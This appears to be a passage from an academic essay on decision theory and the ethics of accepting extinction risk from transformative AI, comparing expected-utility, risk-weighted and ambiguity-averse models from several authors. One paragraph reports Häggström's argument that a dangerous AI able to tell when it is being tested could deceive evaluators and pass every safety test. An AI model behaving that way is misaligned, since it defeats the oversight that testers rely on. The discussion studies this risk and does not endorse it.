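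The comparison is useful because people who decline the operation also die. But the average person in the standard gamble has 40 years left, and so has much more to lose than a patient with a few months left. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let a surgeon offer a healthy woman of 40 an operation that killed 97 per cent of patients, even if the survivors lived for 1,400 years.

Some critics add that transformative AI could leave people worse off than dead, for example if a few people used it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Suppose half of all failures killed everyone, and the other half gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as the years after a success would be good. The highest acceptable risk of failure would then be about 65 per cent instead of 97 per cent.

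Bostrom's 97 per cent cut-off is the risk at which people now alive would have the same life expectancy with or without transformative AI. He lists such cut-offs under the heading "Acceptable AI-risk", but he does not hold that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable all things considered. His calculation omits future generations, and he writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In reply to critics, he said he would not argue that a view concerned only with existing people is correct or that he endorses it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that each part's implications are worth working out separately.

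### How much risk would you take to double your remaining years?

The figure of 97 per cent applies only to someone who would flip a coin between doubling her remaining years and dying at once. To allow for people who would refuse, Bostrom adds a curvature parameter, which makes each extra year worth less than the one before. He sets it at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. If we apply this to the standard gamble, the value of x years is proportional to x<sup>0.74</sup>, and the cut-off becomes

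p* = 1 − (40/B)<sup>0.74</sup>.

This gives 26 per cent for 60 years and 93 per cent for 1,400, so the larger prize still justifies an enormous risk.

A curvature of 0.26 may be too low. Someone with that curvature would refuse the coin flip but accept a 40 per cent chance of immediate death in return for doubling her remaining years. Readers can ask themselves whether they would accept that risk. The largest risk a person would take for one doubling also fixes a cut-off for the AI gamble, provided that she would take the same risk for each further doubling, since 1,400 years is a little more than five doublings of 40.

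| Highest risk she would take to double her remaining years | Cut-off if success gives 60 years | Cut-off if success gives 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 33 per cent | 97 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 26 per cent | 93 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 6 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.6 per cent | 5 per cent |

Someone who would take a 10 per cent risk of death to double her remaining years does not seem especially timid, yet her cut-off for the larger prize is less than half of Bostrom's. The provision about further doublings also matters, because a person might be keen to live for 80 more years instead of 40 but care much less about living for 1,400 instead of 700. Her cut-off would then be lower than the one in the table.

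### Waiting for a safer launch

So far the choice has been between launching the technology now and never launching it. Humanity could also wait while researchers make it safer, and Bostrom's main models concern how long it should wait.

Let m<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate without the technology, which he sets at 1/40, and m<sub>1</sub> the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk of extinction is p<sub>0</sub> if humanity launches today, and safety research reduces it at a rate r, so that after t years it is p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>. If humanity launches at time t, each person can expect to live

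(1 − e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup>)/m<sub>0</sub> + e<sup>−m<sub>0</sub>t</sup> × (1 − p<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−rt</sup>)/m<sub>1</sub>

more years. The first part is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The rest is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. This total is highest if humanity launches once the risk has fallen to

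(m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)/(m<sub>0</sub> + r).

About one person in forty dies during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile only while it removes enough risk to make up for those deaths. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. A party who would accept a 97 per cent risk if the choice were now or never would refuse a 50 per cent risk today, because she could wait nine years for a much safer launch.

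| Yearly cut in a risk that starts at 50 per cent | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | None | 50 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9.4 years | 19 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 years | 3 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 1.7 years | 1 per cent |

The wait is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research is very slow, people die while waiting for little added safety, and if it is very fast, the work is soon finished.

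Bostrom also considers people who discount future years at 3 per cent a year simply because they are further away. For them, the later centuries of a 1,400-year life count for almost nothing, so the now-or-never cut-off falls from 97 to about 44 per cent, or to 15 per cent if success would raise life expectancy only to 60 years. If research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, they would wait for the risk to reach 15 per cent instead of 19.

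A better life after the launch, by contrast, raises the acceptable risk. If each year were twice as good, the now-or-never cut-off with discounting would rise from 44 to 72 per cent. The effect on timing is smaller, and people would launch at a risk of 25 per cent instead of 15. However good life became, they would never launch above 34 per cent while research continued at that pace, because a better life also makes it more important to survive the launch.

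Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system, because researchers could then study it and use it to help them. He expects progress to slow after they have solved the easier problems. He therefore often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly managed pause could do harm, for instance by moving the work to less scrupulous developers or into secret military programmes, or by becoming permanent.

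A pause would also give researchers time to test the system. In another of his models, the finished system's risk is unknown. It could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely and averaging 50 per cent. The more dangerous the system is, the more likely it is to fail each test. If researchers ran one test at the start, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 per cent, and a failure would raise it to about 80. They should therefore choose a policy that responds to test results instead of fixing a launch date in advance.

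This assumes that the tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that safety tests become nearly useless if a system can deceive the people testing it. A dangerous system that can tell when it is being tested might pass every time, and each pass would make researchers more confident for no good reason. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* addresses the related problem of how fast to proceed when nobody knows how much safety further research will produce.

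Critics also complained that Bostrom neglected other ways of living longer. His model does imply that they matter. If people became confident that medicine would soon slow ageing by 90 per cent without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would still be alive after that time. He told his critics that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that it had so far been slow.

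### Wealth and longer life

Economists usually measure the benefits of a technology by how much more people can consume, but extra consumption loses value faster than extra years of life as people get more of each. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), Jones calculated how much extinction risk gains in consumption and lifespan could justify.

He values a year of life by how much a person consumes in it, c, using the formula

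u(c) = ū + c<sup>1−γ</sup>/(1 − γ),

or ū + log c when γ is 1. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that.

When γ is greater than 1, the last part of the formula is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so a year of life can never be worth more than ū. Economists call this kind of utility bounded. If γ is 2, for example, the formula becomes ū − 1/c. Jones sets average American consumption today at 1, and chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption. This fits the usual American valuation of about $250,000 for a year of life, against consumption of about $40,000. With γ at 2, ū is then 7, so a year of life is worth 6 today and would be worth 7 with infinite wealth, an improvement of only one sixth.

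In the version of his model closest to the standard gamble, AI either kills everyone at once or raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year for good. People die at a rate m of 1 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. If ρ is the yearly discount rate after allowing for births, also 1 per cent, and γ is greater than 1, the value of a future in which consumption grows at rate g is

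U(g, m) = ū/(ρ + m) − 1/[(γ − 1)(ρ + m + (γ − 1)g)],

and the risk cut-off is

p* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with successful AI).

When γ is 2, the future is worth 325 without AI. Growth of 10 per cent raises this to about 342, so the cut-off is 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption, starting tomorrow, would raise it to 350, which gives a cut-off of 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average, growth of 10 per cent makes the future worth 458, and the cut-off rises to 29 per cent.

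| Curvature γ | 10 per cent growth | 10 per cent growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer life counts for so much more than wealth because it adds whole years, each as valuable as the years extinction would take away. Jones says the years gained and lost are "in the same units". Extra wealth only improves years people would have had anyway, which most of them already value highly. If AI halved the death rate but did not raise growth, the cut-off at a γ of 2 would still be about 26 per cent.

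The acceptable risk would be even higher if later years counted as much as earlier ones. In a simpler example without discounting, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would be worth a risk of up to 50 per cent. When AI brings only wealth, however, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk. At a γ of 2, lower discounting reduces his cut-off for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, while the cut-off with a halved death rate rises from 30 to 91 per cent. His totals also include people not yet born, though the same formula can describe a single person who discounts her own future at 1 per cent a year.

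If γ is 1 or less, there is no limit to how good a year of life can be, so infinite consumption would justify any extinction risk short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists favour a higher γ anyway.

In an even simpler model, Jones lets people choose how long to use a dangerous AI that provides 10 per cent growth but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year. They should stop when a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then exceeds the gain from another year of growth. With a γ of 1, they stop after 40 years, when they are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of one in three. With a γ of 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 per cent richer and have run a risk of 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should never start, because the threshold for stopping falls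 to five years' consumption and a year of life is already worth six.

These figures describe an average American. Someone much poorer would accept a greater risk to become rich, because extra consumption matters more to her relative to staying alive. A party behind the veil might be a subsistence farmer in Malawi or a lawyer in Boston, so she cannot just adopt the highest risk the lawyer would accept.

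*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) identifies another difference between the risks that Jones adds together. Having children partly protects people who care about them against their own death, because something they love will outlive them, but it gives no such protection against extinction. A father might accept a 5 per cent risk of dying himself in return for better prospects, but refuse the same deal if his daughters would die with him. His cut-off for the AI gamble would be lower than Jones's formula suggests.

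### Why a later model is so much stricter

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar method and reach far more cautious results. They compare a future without transformative AI, in which the economy grows at 1.75 per cent a year, with one in which AI takes over the main decisions. If its goals match people's, growth accelerates enormously, and if they don't, everyone dies at once. With growth of 30 per cent and a discount rate of 3 per cent, the highest acceptable risk is about 45 per cent when the curvature is 1. It falls to 0.28 per cent when the curvature is 1.5, and to about one in 90,000 when it is 2. (They misprint the middle figure in their text as 0.0028 per cent.)

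This is partly because their model leaves out any gain in lifespan. But they also accept much less risk than Jones for gains in wealth alone, mainly because they value staying alive far more. They set the utility of life at zero when a person has only just enough to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At a curvature of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, 430 years of consumption is roughly $17 million.

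Few people act as if a year of their lives were worth that much. If we put Jones's figure of six into Growiec and Prettner's formula, the cut-off at a curvature of 1.5 rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent, and at a curvature of 2 it is about 8 per cent. This more ordinary value of life greatly weakens their cautious conclusion while keeping utility bounded, although they write that the conclusion fails only if utility is unbounded.

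The model also gives surprisingly little weight to extinction in the distant future. On the same assumptions, with a curvature of 1.5, the planner would accept certain human extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, everything after that date accounts for only 0.28 per cent of the value of the future. Readers who find this absurd have reason to be wary of using such a rate for other choices about extinction.

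Growiec and Prettner also conclude that people should invest much more in making AI safe, and Jones agrees on this point. Even if a risk is below the cut-off and may be worth taking, it can still be worth paying to reduce. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the usual American valuation of a life at $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's income per head.

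How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works, which nobody knows. He therefore ran 10 million simulations, with an extinction risk between 0 and 2 per cent and a wide range of assumptions about how far money could reduce it. On average, the best amount to spend was about 8 per cent of national income, even for people who cared nothing about future generations. In a third of the simulations, the best amount was zero because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. A party behind the veil should therefore ask what it would cost to lower p before deciding whether p is low enough.

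### Aaronson's 2 per cent

Some people set a limit by intuition rather than deriving one from a model. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts his at perhaps 2 per cent. He calls it his "Faust parameter", the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

Some readers took this for his estimate of the danger. When pressed for one, he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2 per cent. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead with extreme caution.

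A limit of 2 per cent is very strict when measured in years of life, since someone who counted every year equally would accept that risk for about ten extra months. The limit is close to Jones's cut-off of 1.9 per cent for a person with a γ of 3 who expects AI to make her rich but not to make her live longer. But the benefit Aaronson names is knowledge, which neither Bostrom nor Jones counts separately, and a mathematician might risk more for a proof than for greater wealth. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly argues that economic models of AI leave out much of what would make life good after such a change, because they consider only consumption, total utility and survival.

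Häggström thinks it's dangerous to apply such a limit to one product at a time. If a 2 per cent risk of extinction is acceptable for one new AI model, it would seem to be acceptable for the next one, and for each of its competitors' models as well. After 35 such releases, the chance that humanity is still alive is

0.98<sup>35</sup> ≈ 0.49.

To keep the total risk over 35 releases to 2 per cent, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

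This calculation assumes that the risks are independent, which may not be true. If early releases do no harm because they were built with sound methods, later ones built the same way are probably safer than they first seemed. But each new system may be more capable than the last, so a good record with weaker systems is limited evidence that stronger ones are safe.

Under expected utility, the limit on acceptable risk applies to all releases combined, not to each one separately. Someone who would accept a one-in-three risk for 20 extra years can receive those 20 years only once. If 35 releases each brought an equal proportional increase in life expectancy, raising it from 40 years to 60 in total, she should accept a risk of only about 1.2 per cent from each. A company that weighs each new model's risk against everything AI might one day achieve is counting the same benefits many times.

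### What people actually want

Häggström's other objection, in *Full speed ahead!*, is that people do not want what these models assume they want. He imagines asking an average person what chance of being killed in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that she would think the question was mad and would not answer 95 per cent, 20 per cent or even 1 per cent. Someone could reply that she is confused about her own interests and would accept the gamble if she thought it through. Häggström calls that reply paternalistic, and says he does not favour paternalism that gives people longer lives at a 95 per cent risk of killing them all.

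He is guessing how people would answer, and those who laugh at the question may not believe such a long life is possible. A woman who scoffs at living to 1,000 might feel differently about a treatment that would let her see her grandchildren grow up. Still, the objection is serious for anyone who follows Harsanyi, because his observer has to adopt people's own preferences. If most people are far more cautious about their lives than a curvature of 0.26 implies, the observer should use their level of caution instead of that figure.

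Bostrom accepts that people care about more than their own remaining years, but argues that these concerns partly cancel out. For example, a grandmother may want to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake, while they want to hurry it for hers. Häggström answers that this argument covers only people now alive, and that he also cares about future generations.

Other critics told Bostrom that almost everyone wants humanity to continue, and pointed out that governments plan far ahead for climate change and nuclear waste. He replied that governments spend much less on such problems than on the comfort of people now alive, and often leave their successors large debts. He thought a model limited to existing people was closer to how societies really decide than one that gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. He may well be right about governments, but a party behind the veil is supposed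 to choose better than they do.

The largest extinction risk worth taking under expected utility depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and on whether successful AI would bring wealth, longer life or both. The table below puts Bostrom's lifespans into Jones's formula. It assumes that everyone has a life expectancy of 40 years without AI, that successful AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent, and that people discount the future at 1 per cent a year. A year of life is again worth six years of consumption.

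| Curvature γ | Wealth only | Wealth and a life expectancy of 60 years | Wealth and a life expectancy of 1,400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 49% | 87% |
| 2 | 6% | 29% | 72% |
| 3 | 2% | 26% | 70% |

A party who was sure that γ was 2 and that the risk of extinction was 20 per cent would still have to decide whether she expected AI to produce cures. If AI only made people richer, the risk would be more than three times the highest she would accept, but cures that added 20 years of life would be enough to justify it.

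## Are there defensible rules between maximin and expected utility?

Maximin rules out the standard gamble at any risk of extinction, while expected utility allows a risk of almost one in three to give everyone 60 years instead of 40. Someone who finds both answers extreme could give bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the others. She could also be more cautious when she does not know how likely the bad outcomes are. Philosophers have developed rules of both kinds and applied them behind the veil.

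### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak defends a rule she calls risk-weighted expected utility. It builds on a slightly unusual way of calculating an ordinary expected utility, which starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvements one at a time. The worker who might leave her dull job for a start-up is certain of at least 1 unit of utility there. She also has an 80 per cent chance of 3 more units, a 30 per cent chance of another 2 and a 1 per cent chance of a final 1. Her expected utility is therefore

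1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

the same figure as before. But a cautious worker may think that a benefit she has a 30 per cent chance of getting deserves less than 30 per cent of the weight of a certain one. Buchak represents this with a risk function, r, which turns the probability of an improvement into the weight it receives. If r(x) = x², the start-up is worth only

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.1.

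Her present job is worth 4, so she stays.

In general, if an option's outcomes run from the worst, u<sub>1</sub>, to the best, u<sub>m</sub>, and P<sub>k</sub> is the probability of getting at least u<sub>k</sub>, the option's value is

u<sub>1</sub> + Σ<sub>k≥2</sub> r(P<sub>k</sub>) · (u<sub>k</sub> − u<sub>k−1</sub>).

When r(x) = x, the rule is expected utility. When r(x) is zero for every x below 1, an improvement counts for nothing unless it is certain, and the rule becomes maximin. The cautious worker knows she has a 30 per cent chance of doing very well, but she cares more about how things go if she is unlucky. Buchak compares this to dividing goods fairly among one's possible future selves.

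In the standard gamble the worst outcome is 0 years, and the only improvement is B years with probability 1 − p. A party with r(x) = x² therefore accepts the gamble when (1 − p)² × B > 40, and her risk cut-off is

p* = 1 − √(40/B).

That limit is about 18 per cent if success would give everyone 60 years, and 83 per cent if it would give them 1,400. Other risk functions give different limits.

| Risk function | Value of an even chance of a benefit, as a share of its value when certain | Cut-off for 60 years | Cut-off for 1,400 years |
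|---|---|---|---|
| x (expected utility) | 50% | 33% | 97% |
| x<sup>1.5</sup> | 35% | 24% | 91% |
| x² | 25% | 18% | 83% |
| x<sup>2.58</sup> | 17% | 15% | 75% |
| x<sup>10</sup> | 0.1% | 4% | 30% |
| 0 below certainty (maximin) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moderate caution lowers the highest risk of extinction a party would accept, but leaves it well above zero. Even a party who valued a 50 per cent chance of a benefit at a thousandth of the benefit would accept a 30 per cent risk of extinction for the larger prize. A party would refuse every risk only if she gave no weight at all to a benefit that was 99.9 per cent certain.

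Ann, who followed expected utility but valued her years by their square root, had the same 18 per cent limit, so this gamble does not distinguish the two attitudes. They differ in cases like one that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Buchak's rule allows both preferences, but no assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both fit expected utility, because the two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance of something the chooser gets whichever option they pick, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second.

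This flexibility can lead a party to make plans she later wants to abandon. Suppose there is an even chance that ordinary medicine will soon give everyone 60 years, in which case nobody needs the AI gamble. A party with r(x) = x² must decide now whether humanity should gamble if medicine fails, and the risk of extinction from AI is 22 per cent. Planning to gamble is worth about 47.5 years to her and planning not to is worth 45, so she plans to gamble. If medicine then fails, gambling is worth only 36.5 years and not gambling is worth 40, so she no longer wants to carry out her plan. Expected utility never produces this kind of reversal. A defender can say that she should foresee her change of mind and plan around it, but a society that made such plans about AI might find them hard to keep.

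### Being careful with other people's lives

Buchak thinks many risk functions are rational, so her rule alone does not determine how cautious a party should be. She argues that a party behind the veil should adopt a particular degree of caution, because it does not know the risk attitudes of the people it is choosing for.

Buchak's example is an acquaintance who has hurt his shoulder and is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but would make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would leave him in moderate pain from a spasm or mild pain from a pulled muscle. He could reasonably choose either for himself, but you should give him ice, whatever you would choose for your own shoulder. If a pulled muscle were extremely unlikely, you should give him heat. Buchak concludes that we should use someone's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose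 as if he had the most risk-avoidant attitude "within reason".

Buchak does not think that a majority's willingness to take a risk is a good enough reason to impose it on someone whose attitude to risk you don't know. She thinks this even though majority tastes can be a good reason to choose for someone. If most people like chocolate ice cream, that is a good reason to buy chocolate for someone whose tastes you don't know, even though a sizeable minority prefer vanilla.

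She defends the default by considering what you could say to him afterwards. If heat leaves him in agony, it sounds irresponsible to answer that he might have had a spasm. If ice leaves him in moderate pain that heat would have cured, you can say you were trying to avoid the agony. You owe him an explanation either way, but a stronger one when he ends up worse off. She therefore rejects both expected utility, which would require equally strong explanations in the two cases, and maximin, under which he could never complain that you had been too careful.

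For Buchak, caution can go beyond what is "within reason". She treats someone who never drives for fear of an accident as consistent but unreasonable, much like someone who believes on no evidence that a mad scientist controls her finger. In her work on climate change she gave a rough limit, which Mogensen (2022) discusses in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*. She thought that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half was reasonable, but close to the limit. This makes r(½) equal to 1/6. If the rest of the function has the same simple form as the others in the table, it is roughly x<sup>2.58</sup>, and the cut-offs are 15 and 75 per cent. They fall to about 11 and 64 per cent if extra years also lose value at the rate that Bostrom took from health economics. So even a party about as careful with other people's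 lives as Buchak thinks anyone reasonably could be would accept a one-in-ten risk of extinction for 20 more years each.

The shoulder case may be too easy, because the man gives up so little by having the cautious treatment. If he had a fatal illness and the choice was between a dangerous operation and a comfortable last year, it would be much less clear that a stranger should choose the comfortable year for him by default. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, object that the default gives possible complaints of recklessness more weight than complaints of timidity without a principled reason. They suggest using the average of all reasonable attitudes to risk instead, which would put the cut-offs between Buchak's and those of expected utility, or above them if bold attitudes are reasonable too.

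Behind the veil, caution also makes forgoing the technology less attractive, because a cautious party gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and one of these is having a fatal illness in a society that has chosen not to look for a cure. Suppose again that one person in ten is dying and has 2 years left, while the rest have 50. If everyone were certain to get the average of 45.2 years, a party with r(x) = x² would accept a risk of up to 13 per cent for the chance of 60 years. But she might be one of the dying, so forgoing is worth only 2 + 0.9² × 48, or about 41 years, to her, and the highest risk she would accept rises to 17 per cent.

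Buchak uses this reasoning to support relative prioritarianism, a view of justice between those of Rawls and Harsanyi. On this view, everyone's interests count, but they count for more the lower a person ranks in their society. A policy can take 20 units from the well off so that the badly off gain 10, but not 2,000 units for the same gain.

### Does a party know enough to use the rule?

A party can calculate her risk-weighted prospects only if she knows how many people will occupy each position in society. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, argues that she can't be expected to know this when she is choosing the principles for a society's basic structure. For example, a society that aims to maximise average welfare needs firefighters, doctors and teachers, and the wages that would attract them depend on how much people like leisure, whom they have to support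 and even how envious they are. Weithman doubts that anyone could predict from the principle alone how large each class would be. Maximin avoids this difficulty because a party who follows it only has to know how the worst off would fare.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* responds to this kind of objection. Buchak imagines that we discover a law of human behaviour under which a certain set of institutions always puts 60 per cent of people in the upper class and 20 per cent in each of two other classes. The veil should hide facts that would tempt a party to favour herself, such as her own class, but knowing the sizes of the classes would not tempt her. If the sizes are irrelevant to justice for some other reason, she can know them and still follow a rule that ignores them.

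Weithman replies that the veil is not only for impartiality. Like Rawls, he thinks the most basic principles of justice should apply to people simply as free and equal persons. If parties chose one principle for societies with a large upper class and another for the rest, they would be taking the size of that class for granted. They could not then use the principle to criticise its size, even if injustice had produced it.

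This is a serious objection to using Buchak's rule to choose a constitution, but it is much weaker against using the rule for the AI gamble. Weithman limits his argument to the basic structure, and says that decisions about scarce medical resources or climate change will almost surely need facts about particular societies. A decision about AI is more like these than like choosing a constitution. The simplest version of the gamble does not require knowing the size of any class, because everyone has the same prospects, but it does require a value for p, which the veil cannot provide.

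### When nobody knows the probability

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, looks for a compromise between Harsanyi and Rawls on what the parties know. Harsanyi's parties are fully confident in their probabilities, Rawls's have no probabilities, and Stefánsson's have estimates they do not fully trust.

He uses two coins to explain why this might matter. You know that one is fair and that the other has either two heads or two tails, but you have no idea which. Someone offers you $10 if a coin of your choice lands heads. Your best estimate of the chance is one half for both coins, yet many people would pay more to bet on the fair one. This preference for known probabilities over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion, and experimenters have found it in students, trade union leaders, actuaries and executives.

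Stefánsson argues that preferring the fair coin is a kind of risk aversion. Someone who is averse to risk about money prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Similarly, someone who prefers the fair coin prefers a certain 50 per cent chance of winning to an even chance of either a 100 per cent chance or none. Going from no chance to an even chance matters more to her than going from an even chance to certainty. If this is a reasonable form of caution, then under Buchak's principle the parties should adopt it when they choose for others. Buchak's own formula cannot represent this caution, because the formula uses a single probability for each outcome and so treats the two coins alike.

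Suppose that success would give everyone 60 years, and that a party knows only that p lies between 5 and 50 per cent. Counting every year equally, she could reason in different ways:

| Figure she uses for p | Expected years from the gamble | Choice against 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent, the most hopeful | 57 | Accept |
| 27.5 per cent, the midpoint | 43.5 | Accept |
| 50 per cent, the most pessimistic | 30 | Forgo |

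She could also compromise by giving some weight to each end of the range, and would then accept the gamble if the pessimistic end got less than about 63 per cent of the weight. If she used the midpoint but weighted outcomes by r(x) = x², she would refuse the gamble, because the midpoint of 27.5 per cent is above her limit of 18 per cent. With a prize of 1,400 years, she would accept the gamble either way, because even a 50 per cent risk is below her cut-off.

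Always using the most pessimistic estimate is much less extreme than maximin because it still considers how likely the worst outcome is. But the result depends on where the range of estimates ends, and people who disagree about AI also disagree about that. If an expert persuaded her that p was at most 30 per cent, the gamble would be worth at least 42 years and she would accept it.

Pessimism does not always favour forgoing the technology, because the risks of a world without it are also uncertain. If the chance that something else would soon kill everyone were between zero and 30 per cent, the most pessimistic figure for forgoing would be 28 years. A party who assumed the worst about both options would then take the gamble, provided that the gamble's 50 per cent already included such dangers.

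Unlike the first coin, the second lets you find out how it will land by looking at it. AI may be similar. If p is either 5 or 50 per cent, and research could show which before anyone had to decide, a party could launch only in the safer case. She would then have equal chances of 57 and 40 expected years, an average of 48.5. This is five years better than gambling on the midpoint, so she should wait for the research if the delay shortened her expected life by less than that. An expected-utility maximiser has the same reason to wait, even with no dislike of ambiguity.

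The AI case gives some support to Buchak's view that risk avoidance is a better basis for worst-case reasoning than ambiguity aversion. People fear a 50 per cent chance of extinction mainly because extinction would be so bad, and they would still fear it if scientists established that the chance was exactly 50 per cent. But a party could be averse to both risk and ambiguity.

Stefánsson shows that ambiguity aversion behind the veil leads to a form of egalitarianism in which the value of one person's good life depends partly on how well others live. He allows that readers might instead conclude that the veil is too sensitive to small changes in its assumptions to settle such questions. Chung (2022), in *When utilitarianism dominates justice as fairness*, likewise points out that rationality alone is not enough to establish maximin, expected utility or Buchak's rule. Each also requires assumptions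 about what the parties know and how they feel about risk.

### Futures worse than extinction

A permanent tyranny that kept most people in pain might be worse than extinction. If so, a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcome would give that weight to the tyranny, and extinction might look like the cautious choice.

Pettigrew (2022) makes this argument in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priority is to make sure humanity has a long and good future. He measures value in years of extremely happy human life, and counts a year of equally intense suffering as being as bad as a happy year is good. He distinguishes four futures. In the long futures, humanity lasts a billion years, with about 10 billion people alive at any time.

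| Future | Value | Probability | Weight if r(x) = x<sup>1.5</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10<sup>11</sup> | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10<sup>4</sup> | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10<sup>19</sup> | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

Pettigrew then imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation would raise it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Each would change the chances of the other futures in proportion. The Happy Future Fund is far better by expected utility because the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one. A donation to it is worth about a billion years of happy life.

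The last column reverses this result. The risk function gives less weight to the small chance of the best outcome and more to the small chance of the worst, so misery gets almost five times the weight of happiness. A donor with this attitude to risk should give to the Quiet End Foundation. She isn't especially risk-averse by ordinary standards. Pettigrew compares her to a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 35 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

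Pettigrew extends the argument to donors who are not cautious themselves. Suppose a climber is leading seven friends up a mountain on one rope. If she falls on the next stretch, they will all be badly hurt. Five of the eight would go on and three would turn back, but she cannot consult them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. He finds Buchak's default too strong, since under it a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious could determine the choice. It would also be odd if a government could not build a nuclear power station because a few reasonable people feared it. But he argues that most people are averse to risk, so even a weaker principle might require every donor to favour extinction.

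Maximin is the extreme case. It would require an action that made painless extinction certain if survival carried any chance of a future worse than extinction, even if that chance was one in a trillion and survival would otherwise be wonderful. If the action only made extinction more likely, maximin would be indifferent, because every option would still have the miserable future as its worst outcome. On Pettigrew's figures, risk-weighted expected utility starts to favour extinction at an exponent of about 1.4, well before it approaches maximin.

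The possibility of such futures also changes the AI gamble. Suppose that failure, instead of killing people, gave them as many years as success would, each as bad as a year after success would be good. A party with r(x) = x² would then accept a risk of failure of only 9 per cent for a prize of 60 years, or 28 per cent for 1,400. She would never accept more than about 29 per cent, however large the prize, because the possible suffering would grow with it. A party who maximised expected utility would accept up to 17 per cent for 60 years and 49 per cent for 1,400, but never more than 50 per cent.

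### Replies to the case for extinction

Pettigrew says he does not know what to conclude from the result, and he expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject one of his premises. He does not recommend giving money to hasten extinction.

Pettigrew's probability for the miserable future is open to question. If it were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10 million, the donor with an exponent of 1.5 should support survival after all. Nobody has good evidence for either figure. The values he assigns to the futures are also open to question, because art, science and friendship might make the happy future much better without making the miserable one any worse. At the same exponent, the happy future would have to be roughly three times as good as he assumes to change the result. Pettigrew considers the reply that people want humanity to continue, and answers that they want it to continue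 in a good way.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply, more practically, that someone who fears a miserable future can try to prevent the misery, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism, war or factory farming. However cautious the person is, shifting a given amount of probability from miserable futures to good ones is better than shifting it to extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that humanity could end peacefully. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and violent methods might fail and leave the survivors in the kind of world the person feared.

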